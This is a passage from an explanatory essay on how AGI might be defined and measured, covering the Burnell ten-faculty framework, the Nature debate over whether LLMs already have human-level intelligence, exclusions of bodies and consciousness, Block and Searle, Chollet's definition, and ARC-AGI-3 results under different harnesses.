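Researchers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because real-world situations require knowledge and abilities that people usually don't fully develop until adulthood, often through formal education. Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

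Scores must also be combined within each faculty. For example, tests of memory for facts and memory for events have to produce one memory score. The paper suggests either simply aggregating the results or using an item-response model, which accounts for how difficult each question is. It also calls for error margins, partly because an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

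Much of this is still a plan. When Google published the framework in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues also announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests. It covered the five faculties where existing tests were weakest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The paper contains no results for real systems, only three example profiles:

- A system that falls below the human median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and is likely to struggle in some real-world situations.
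- A system above the median on all ten is likely to perform well in many real-world situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although testers should look further before drawing conclusions.

Some readers have mistaken the middle profile for a definition of AGI. The training company Enterprise DNA wrote that a system would have to match median human performance in all ten areas to qualify, and it credited the paper with a detailed map of where current systems trail the average person. The paper contains no such requirement or map. The mistake about the threshold is understandable because Genewein and colleagues, whose paper shares a co-author with this one, define AGI by median human performance on most, but not all, tasks.

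Burnell and colleagues come closest to setting a threshold when they write that a system lagging behind humans on even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. This makes keeping up with humans on every faculty necessary for human-level generality. They don't say that it would be sufficient, or that "lagging" means falling below the median.

### Above the median on everything

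If someone adopted the median as the threshold for all ten faculties, most people would fail, as they would under the ten-ability definition considered earlier. The share who pass depends on how strongly people's abilities correlate. Psychologists call the tendency of abilities to correlate positively the positive manifold. The table gives the share for several correlations, again assuming that scores follow a joint normal distribution.

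| Correlation between each pair of abilities | People above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.8 | About 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

If the correlation between abilities is 0.5, the chance that a person is above the median on all ten is 1 in 11. Each score can be treated as the sum of a general part, shared by all of a person's scores, and a part specific to that ability, with both parts varying equally around zero. The person is above the median on all ten abilities if the general part outweighs the lowest of the ten specific parts. Because the normal distribution is symmetrical, this is as likely as one particular number being the largest of 11 random draws.

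Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. Such a system outperforms at least half of the sample on each faculty, but the people it outperforms differ from one faculty to the next. By the same arithmetic, if the correlation between faculties is 0.5, a system just above the median on everything would outperform only about 1 person in 11 on all ten. Most of the others would be better than the system at some things and worse at others.

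The positive manifold also helps to explain why averages work fairly well for people. Someone with a high average on an intelligence test is unlikely to have no memory at all, so the average gives some assurance about the separate abilities. It gives much less assurance about a machine such as GPT-5, which scored full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. *A Definition of AGI* cites research showing that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in training. But this correlation only means that models trained with more computing power tend to do better on many tests, and all of those models could still lack the same ability.

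## Leaving things out: bodies, consciousness and perfection

A missing ability counts against a machine only if the definition of AGI includes that ability. Suppose testers draw up 100 tasks, 25 of them physical, and set a pass mark of 90 per cent. A machine completes 70 of the 75 desk tasks but only 2 of the physical ones, so it fails with 72 per cent. If the definition excludes physical tasks, the same machine passes with 93 per cent.

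When a definition of AGI excludes something, a system doesn't need it but may still have it. For example, a robot could be an AGI under a definition that leaves out bodies. Some exclusions make a definition harder to meet. If a drafter left out arithmetic because calculators already do it, every machine would lose some easy marks.

A drafter may exclude a property from a definition of AGI because it is irrelevant to intelligence, as height is, because nobody can measure it, or because the machine that someone wants to call AGI lacks it. Including a property that nobody can measure would leave every verdict open, but the property may still be essential to intelligence, so a drafter who excludes it for that reason should admit that the definition has become a proxy. Wanting a machine to qualify is not a valid reason to exclude a property, although an exclusion that began that way may turn out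 to be justified. Since people rarely admit to this motive, it helps to ask whether the drafter would have excluded the same ability if machines had been good at it.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, rely on four exclusions to argue that AGI already exists. Their article appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and they work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. The machines they have in mind are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

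1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists of breadth, meaning abilities in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It has no exact threshold.
3. It does not require perfection, universality, similarity to humans or superintelligence.
4. People judge each other's general intelligence by behaviour, and the same evidence should count for machines.
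5. The best LLMs behave with enough breadth and depth to qualify.
6. Therefore, if individual humans have general intelligence, these LLMs have it too.

The first premise excludes the view, held by Alison Gopnik and some other psychologists, that general intelligence does not exist even in people. Chen and colleagues call this view coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI. They add that Turing would have shared their assumption. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts this in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, because Turing asked in his 1950 paper whether machines can think and hardly used the word "intelligence". According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Turing also expected a different kind of machine to pass his test, a "child machine" that people would raise much as they raise children.

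Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and refine it by considering cases. A person clearly has general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, however fast it calculates.

They exclude perfection because few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism, and universality because nobody can do every cognitive task. They also exclude superintelligence, since no human has it. All these exclusions rest on a comparison with individual people, and they address the complaint that many definitions of AGI set a standard no human meets. But the comparison can't justify excluding similarity to humans, because every human has that. The argument for that exclusion depends instead on imaginary cases, such as intelligent aliens, and on the claim that the human brain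 is only one possible design for a mind.

Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California San Diego. The lowest is the Turing-test level, which requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study at the university, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The expert level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the best LLMs have reached the first two levels, and they don't require the third for general intelligence because so few humans reach it.

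These tiers record what a machine can do, but a claim that it can do "almost all" tasks also depends on what it can't do. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. An olympiad medal would confirm the first score without revealing the second. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that better benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't test all of them.

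A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thought the comparison with individuals was too generous to LLMs. An LLM has far more data, memory and energy than any person, so the commenter would expect it to match a person with similar resources. The commenter likened testing it against ordinary people to firing a projectile from a cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and declaring that flight has been achieved. This is a fair point about efficiency but a less persuasive one about ability. The projectile fails to fly like a bird because it can't steer or land, not because the cannon used too much powder.

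### Judging machines as people judge each other

Much of the argument depends on the fourth premise. When people assess each other's intelligence, Chen and colleagues write, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". People infer intelligence from conversation and problem solving. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and Chen and colleagues think machines should be judged in the same way.

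The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. He imagines a lookup table that pairs every possible input with a suitable reply. A machine using the table could pass any typed test, but only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because covering 200-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would take up to 10⁸⁰⁰ entries, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because his point is conceptual.

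The example shows that "intelligent" can't simply mean "produces the right answers". It is weaker against the claim that right answers are evidence of intelligence, which is all the fourth premise needs. Since no real machine can store every answer, one that handles a great many new problems must be working out at least some of them.

Maudlin's second, stronger point is that people who infer intelligence from behaviour also use what they know about the behaviour's source. A shopper can normally identify fruit at a glance, but has to look more closely after learning that the shop also sells convincing imitations. Similarly, a good essay is better evidence of understanding when the reader knows that a person wrote it without help. Asking for more evidence from a machine that learned from billions of human sentences is therefore not a bias. The argument doesn't establish how much more evidence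 to ask for, and when another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance would persuade him on its own, he said no.

Replies published in *Nature* also focus on what produces the behaviour. *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026) argues that humans and LLMs are not comparable black boxes, because nobody fully understands how the human mind works, whereas engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting text. On this view, statistical prediction is enough to explain what an LLM does, without adding intelligence to the explanation. Establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour.

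This standard seems impossible to meet. Every machine does what its mechanism makes it do, so a machine would count as less intelligent as engineers understood it better. People would also stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Knowing how engineers trained a system is also different from knowing how it solves a problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

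In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus expand their reply in *Nature* and argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could do the same with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they reasoned flexibly in general. In a more direct comparison, people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. Their final verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the LLMs tended to answer confidently. This comparison is more useful than an appeal to hidden mechanisms because testers can observe the difference in behaviour.

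Marcus and his co-authors also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the historical meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that later writers weakened it by defining it through benchmarks or economic value instead. Their account fits the 2007 book that popularised the term, but not Gubrud's 1997 paper, which defined such systems partly by their use in industry and war. We therefore can't tell from the term's history which definition is correct.

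The philosopher Edward Feser objects to the way the argument begins. In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he writes that anyone who attributes intelligence to a machine must first explain what its intelligence would consist in, which is a metaphysical question, and how anyone could know, which is an epistemological one. He accuses Chen and colleagues of begging questions. The charge fits some of their imaginary cases. For example, they count an oracle that answers every question accurately as intelligent, but readers need not agree unless they already think that accurate answers are enough for intelligence.

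### Errors and goals

Critics often point out that LLMs "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as if they were facts. Chen and colleagues reply that this is becoming less common, and that people also have false memories and cognitive biases and are often confident when they are wrong. They argue that such errors can't disqualify a machine, since people make them and are still generally intelligent.

This is a good reason not to require perfection, but it doesn't show that human and LLM errors are alike. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, notes that LLMs make mistakes that people don't. A further commenter adds that philosophy professors can say roughly which topics they are shaky on and would probably make their errors there, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. Knowing the limits of one's own knowledge is a cognitive ability, so a machine that lacked it would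 have a gap in its abilities that can't be excused on the grounds that AGI needn't be perfect.

The paper gives a similar reply to the complaint that LLMs need far more examples than a child does. It argues that someone who takes ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who takes one. That is true of chess, but humans can also pick up an unfamiliar skill from a few examples, and a slow learner does worse at that.

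Another common objection is that LLMs have no agency. Chen and colleagues accept that the models of early 2026 don't form independent goals and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare LLMs to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when consulted. They think such a system would be intelligent, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

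Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that this needs far more argument. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. A commenter on Leiter Reports suggested that generality might require this because nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so the system has to work out what is worth doing. The commenter added that if a user always does that part, the general intelligence belongs to the user. Another commenter answered that reasoning models already appear to set their own subgoals, and that they probably lack independent goals because companies want predictable models and design them that way.

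Separating the two sorts of goal removes some of the disagreement. A bookkeeper told only to "sort out the accounts" has to decide what needs doing and in what order, but not whether the company deserves to exist. A machine that couldn't make the first kind of decision would fail at ordinary cognitive work, so a definition based on such work already covers that ability.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that whether a definition should require the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing depends partly on values. Most definitions treat intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are, which encourages developers to build machines that serve any purpose. A definition that counted judgement about goals would favour machines that could object to an instruction.

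### The body

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". At least two of those activities need a body. The coffee test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, needs one too. A machine passes if it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, search the cupboards, work out an unfamiliar coffee maker and handle everything without breaking it.

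Such a simple errand is a hard test because of Moravec's paradox, which dates from 1988. Tasks that people find easy tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse. Computers performed complex calculations long before most robots could fold laundry or turn a doorknob. The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but abstract thought only recently. People barely notice the skills they use to pick up a cup because those skills work so well.

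Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The later definition excludes some largely cognitive work as well as manual work, since nobody can teach a class of seven-year-olds or question a nervous witness in quite the same way from a desk.

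If Mitchell is right, people excluded the body at least partly because it was inconvenient, but that doesn't show the exclusion is wrong. Chen and colleagues defend it on the grounds that motor ability is separate from general intelligence. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this didn't make him less intelligent. They conclude that critics who demand a body show an "anthropocentric bias".

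Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues' own definition is anthropocentric, since it measures machines by the tasks that humans can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the radio alien may be intelligent without being an AGI in the sense they started with. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, identifies a similar slip between "general intelligence" and "AGI". It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues could reply that controlling a body isn't a "cognitive" task. That would make their definition consistent, but the exclusion would then depend on the word "cognitive" rather than on the alien example.

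The Hawking example has another weakness. As Conner noted, many people who emphasise bodies do so because a general intelligence has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Hawking did this throughout his life. Doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease when he was 21, so he had grown up walking, reaching and handling things. His case shows that someone can remain highly intelligent after losing most movement, but not whether a mind could become generally intelligent without ever having had a body.

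Brian Leiter, the law professor who runs Leiter Reports, gives an example of what written text may leave out. Judges sometimes decide cases partly on political or economic grounds that they don't mention in their written opinions. An LLM that has learned from those opinions therefore decides cases by the official rules, as a law student would. Another commenter replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, because someone with no experience of courts would make the same mistake and could correct it once a judge explained.

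Testers can also test knowledge of the physical world separately from control of a body. In the coffee test, for instance, the machine could watch through a camera and direct a person through an earpiece. If the person followed every instruction literally and still failed to make coffee, the machine's understanding would be at fault. If the machine succeeded this way but failed with a robot, the remaining problem would be motor control or the robot itself.

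### A nurse and an accountant

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that the facts can't settle whether a definition should include physical tasks. Philosophers call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health, because it both describes and evaluates. Deciding which tasks demonstrate intelligence partly means deciding which tasks are valuable, and a definition that leaves out physical tasks values mental ones more highly. The choice can also influence which machines companies build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise "Levels of AGI" for excluding physical tasks without explanation, even though testers can score these at least as easily as many mental tasks.

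Two jobs show how much it matters whether a definition excludes physical work. Suppose an accountant spends 38 hours of a 40-hour week at a desk and 2 hours counting stock in a warehouse. A nurse spends 12 hours on records, dose calculations and care plans, and 28 hours washing patients, changing dressings, taking blood and watching for signs of trouble. A machine does all the desk work in both jobs as well as they do, but none of the rest.

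| | Accountant | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work the machine can do | 38 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Score if every task counts | 95% | 30% |
| Score if physical tasks do not count | 100% | 100% |

Excluding physical tasks gives the machine a perfect score in both jobs. The definition describes the accountant's work well, but a hospital that relied on the machine would still need someone for most of the nurse's hours. No measurement can show that the exclusion is wrong. Anyone using the definition has to decide whether the 28 hours matter for the question they are asking.

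That much of the argument holds, but leaving out physical work doesn't necessarily mean thinking less of it. An economist who wants to know when office jobs are at risk can exclude nursing because it belongs to a different question. The value judgement becomes harder to defend when someone announces without qualification that machines have reached "human level", because that description of what humans do omits most of a nurse's work.

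The nurse's work also shows that the boundary is hard to draw. While washing a patient, she notices that his skin is clammy and that he is slower to answer than he was that morning, so she calls a doctor. This takes perception and judgement, but she can do it only because she is in the room, touching the patient. If she types her observations into a computer and it recommends calling the doctor, the computer has done the easier half of the task, and a tester who credits it with the whole decision is including the nurse's work.

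### Consciousness

Most definitions of AGI leave out consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. Gubrud excluded it as irrelevant to the practical jobs he had in mind. Morris and colleagues left it out of "Levels of AGI" because researchers have little insight into the processes inside many AI systems. They accept that future definitions could include such processes if researchers learn to measure them. A commenter on Leiter Reports observes that LLMs' denials of consciousness are not evidence either way, because developers have trained LLMs to say they aren't conscious.

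Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention another possible reason to leave out consciousness, which is that nobody yet knows whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results. A definition shouldn't settle that empirical question in advance. If some cognitive tasks require consciousness, an unconscious machine will fail at them, so the definition won't need a separate consciousness requirement. If none do, the requirement would exclude machines that meet every other part of the definition.

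"Strong AI", as the philosopher John Searle defined it in 1980, is the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. "Weak AI" is the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle rejected strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His 1980 argument was more about understanding than conscious experience, but he later argued that only a being capable of consciousness can really mean or understand anything.

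Strong AI is therefore a claim about whether programs can understand, not a higher level of AGI. Searle's targets included 1970s programs that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. If strong AI were true, even a program that simple could understand a story while falling far short of AGI. A computer could also do every human job without understanding any of the work, if strong AI were false.

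Chen and colleagues don't discuss consciousness directly, as Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) notes, but they can't avoid Searle's question about understanding. Some critics say that LLMs lack a model of the world and so don't really understand it. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan objected on Daily Nous that this conflicts with the Chinese room, which they don't address. The man in the room could also answer hypothetical questions by following the rules. Their defenders would have to say either that the room as a whole understands Chinese, a reply Searle knew and rejected, or that AGI doesn't require understanding in his sense. The second answer fits their focus on behaviour better, but it makes their claim that machines have joined humans in "the space of general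 intelligence" less dramatic than it sounds.

Leaving consciousness out of a definition matters little for judging what work a machine can do, but it matters more for deciding how people should treat the machine. The commenter on Leiter Reports who discounted LLMs' denials of consciousness also suggested that people care whether LLMs have human intelligence partly because they have to decide whether LLMs are moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. A machine could meet every performance-based definition and still leave that undecided, because people couldn't tell from its test scores whether it could suffer.

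## When a different mechanism does the same job

A machine that lacks a human ability may still be able to do the same job by a different mechanism, which is called functional reproduction. For example, a language model that retains nothing between conversations can greet a returning customer by name if the software around it looks up the name.

The idea relies on the vision scientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between three levels of describing an information-processing system. The computational level is what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and how it represents its data, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. To add 47 and 38, a child adds the units, carries the one and adds the tens. A calculator converts both numbers to binary and adds them electronically. They perform the same computation with different algorithms and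 hardware.

Whether two systems do the same job also depends on how the job is described. The child and the calculator do the same job if it is to find the sum, but the calculator fails if the job is to show working that a teacher can mark.

The main argument for counting a system that does the same job by a different mechanism extends Chen and colleagues' point that people judge each other by their behaviour. Some people do mental arithmetic by picturing an abacus and others by reciting number facts, and an employer who needs correct totals has no reason to prefer either. Burnell and colleagues apply the same principle to machines. They cite Marr to explain that their ten faculties describe what a system accomplishes without prescribing its design. In their view, "short-term" and "long-term" memory are mechanisms of the human brain that may not be relevant to AI, so testers should measure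 only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

There is a practical argument too. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders couldn't apply a definition that specified the mechanism.

*A Definition of AGI* leans against accepting a different mechanism as a substitute. Its test battery measures human abilities separately because a system might pass a broader task through "compensatory strategies" while lacking one of those abilities.

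### Remembering a client for a year

Suppose an account manager has a one-hour call with a client every week for a year. A machine could do the same job without a memory like hers by writing notes and rereading them before each call, searching a database of transcripts, or holding every transcript in its context window (the text a model can take into account at once). The table gives rough expectations, not measurements.

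| Task | Person | Rereads notes | Searches a database | Holds everything in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the contract's renewal date | Usually | Yes, if noted | Yes | Yes |
| Quote what the client said in March | Rarely | Only if noted | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a topic that upset the client in March | Usually | Only if noted | Only if something prompts a search | Usually |
| Notice that complaints began after a staff change | Often | Only if both were noted | Only with the right searches | Often |
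| Get better at handling the client | Yes | Partly, through written advice | Partly | Partly, by following past examples |

The substitutes work best for facts that someone asks for directly. A calendar alert can also replace prospective memory (remembering to do something at the right moment), and it is more reliable than most people.

The mechanisms give different results when nobody knew in advance what would matter. The note-taker has to decide in March what will be worth knowing in November. A database keeps everything, but the machine has to detect that a search is needed. The account manager also forgets a great deal, but a remark in November may remind her of something from March that she never thought important.

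A long context avoids both problems until it fills up. At 150 words a minute, 50 one-hour calls with a client come to 450,000 words, or roughly 600,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million-token window would hold that client's calls, but not those of all twenty clients the account manager may well have.

*A Definition of AGI* calls such substitutes "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another. Its main example is the use of a long context in place of long-term storage. According to the paper, this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Its other example is a system that searches outside documents before it answers. The search makes up for unreliable recall of what the model learned in training, and it hides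 the lack of a memory that grows with the system's own experience.

These are mostly complaints that the substitutes work badly, which better engineering could fix. The paper suggests one remedy, an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as the model gains experience. Its warning about testing is harder to address through engineering. A substitute can succeed on the tasks that testers happened to choose and fail on similar ones, so testers need to ask questions that the notes weren't written to answer.

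Burnell and colleagues point out that if a tester wants to measure memory for historical events and the system looks them up on the internet, the test measures only the system's ability to search. They leave it to testers to decide which tools to allow in each test.

One way to decide whether looking something up counts as remembering it is to ask where the information came from. A system's notes from last week's call record its own experience, while an encyclopedia records what other people know. Internet access wouldn't invalidate a memory test about the call, because the answers aren't online, but it would invalidate one about the Congress of Vienna. A history teacher who only wants correct answers might still find a system that looks them up just as useful as one that remembers them.

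### Block's lookup table and Searle's room

Some philosophers think that a machine could do every such task perfectly and still lack intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on "the character of the internal information processing that produces it". This implies that two systems could behave identically, whatever anyone said to them, yet only one might be intelligent.

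The cause of a behavior might matter, as it does for ordinary actions. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* describes a series of arm movements that would be a throw with one mental cause but a dance to shake off ants with another.

Block's main argument uses a machine like the lookup table that Maudlin described. Programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour and keep those in which the machine's side sounds sensible. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line. If the judge could make only 10 different remarks at each turn, a three-turn conversation would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 prepared replies. Like Maudlin, Block concludes that such a machine would sound intelligent without being intelligent.

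The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that this machine isn't intelligent, but in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) he argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner workings. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites romantic poetry while someone whispers the lines to him. However, the comparison seems to support Block, because the woman listening couldn't tell from the words alone that someone was whispering.

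Small lookup tables do exist. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, publishes puzzle tests for AI. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, consists of short video games, 25 of which are public. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. The program would fail on a new game. Block's machine avoids this kind of failure only because its table already covers everything a judge could type within the hour.

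Block claims that some internal processes don't produce intelligence, but he leaves open whether more than one kind does. A model that rereads its notes on a client still has to interpret them and apply them to a question that nobody has answered in advance, so it does much more than Block's machine.

Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows a rulebook for symbols he can't read, is meant to apply to every program, however sophisticated. Searle's reason is that programs manipulate symbols according to their form, and form alone doesn't give a symbol meaning.

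In reply to Searle's Chinese room argument, some critics said that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle rejected this "systems reply" because the man in the room could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The man would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders can respond that his head would contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one couldn't tell whether the other understood Chinese. Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot whose cameras would connect its symbols to objects. Searle replied that the camera signals would reach the man as more symbols.

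Searle's argument is compatible with a machine succeeding at every task. So if a definition of AGI required understanding in his sense, no performance test could show that a machine qualified.

### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet's definition restricts how a system came to perform well, but not how it works. As ARC Prize quotes it, intelligence is a measure of how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system has before it starts a task, whether from birth or from its designers. Experience is the practice or data it then receives. Generalisation difficulty reflects how much the test differs from that experience.

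Chollet's formal version measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs. A much simplified form is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Suppose two players reach a skill of 80 at an unfamiliar card game. Both have priors of 1, and the difficulty is also 1, but one player needed 1 unit of experience and the other needed 99. The quick learner scores 80/2 = 40 and the slow learner scores 80/100 = 0.8, so for this game the quick learner is 50 times as intelligent, though they play equally well.

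Chollet includes priors and experience because developers can make a system excellent at almost any chosen task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. Its performance on that task is then poor evidence of how it would cope with one they hadn't prepared it for.

Chen and colleagues' objection that a slow learner can end up playing chess just as well also applies to this definition, but it is weaker for jobs that keep changing. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it.

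A fair comparison also has to account for the priors people are born with. The ARC tests are designed to require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can block one another, or that some things act with a purpose. They leave out words, numbers and conventions like green meaning "go".

It is harder to control what a model has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right number codes for the colours in an earlier ARC test, although its instructions hadn't mentioned the codes or named the test. This suggests its training data included many similar puzzles. Developers can have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, until few test puzzles are really new to it. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not.

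### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the test applies this idea to unfamiliar games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. Official scores come from private games that were deliberately made different from the public ones.

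To score each completed level, testers divide the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the machine took, then square the result. A machine that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Testers cap the score for machines that beat the baseline and give later levels more weight.

This measures only part of what Chollet defined, because it counts the machine's experience of the game itself but not its earlier training or the reasoning between moves. The foundation describes every game as solvable by people because at least two of the ten who tried it finished it, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

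When the test launched in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference lies mainly in the harness. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward notes that it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own context-management tools, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations (compaction).

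| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. The adapter added about 36 points at maximum effort and about 45 at high effort. The best adapter run was cheaper too, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

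This is close to an experimental version of the client example, since one model played the same games with two kinds of memory. Astra wrote good notes, using a compact shorthand it had invented for object positions, the rules it had inferred and its planned moves. Even so, its score fell by more than a third of the available marks when it relied on them.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

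TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8. But the adapter doesn't fully account for Astra's 99.9 per cent. When OpenAI gave Sol retained reasoning and compaction on the public games, its score rose from 13.3 to only 38.3 per cent.

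### Whether the harness belongs to the system

In its original paper, the foundation planned to report official scores without a harness, because it had concluded that scores obtained with one reflect the cleverness of the harness's designers as well as the model's. Researchers had built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

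OpenAI objected that the official test setup was not neutral either. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

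The comparison with humans supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give people and machines the same procedure, but the people who played these games could remember what they had just been thinking and didn't have to start each move from written notes. ARC Prize can reply that deciding what to write down is itself a test of intelligence, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. That is a reasonable extra condition, but a person who failed the games under it would still be generally intelligent.

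Outsiders also can't easily tell where a model ends and its harness begins, which is partly why Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system. The foundation acknowledges in its own paper that a model may be using tools on the company's side of the connection, where testers can't see them. It expects the best general ideas from harnesses to move to that side, as step-by-step reasoning did when it went from an outside technique to part of OpenAI's o1 model. If OpenAI built compaction into Astra in the same way, the Standard score might rise without any change in how the whole system worked.

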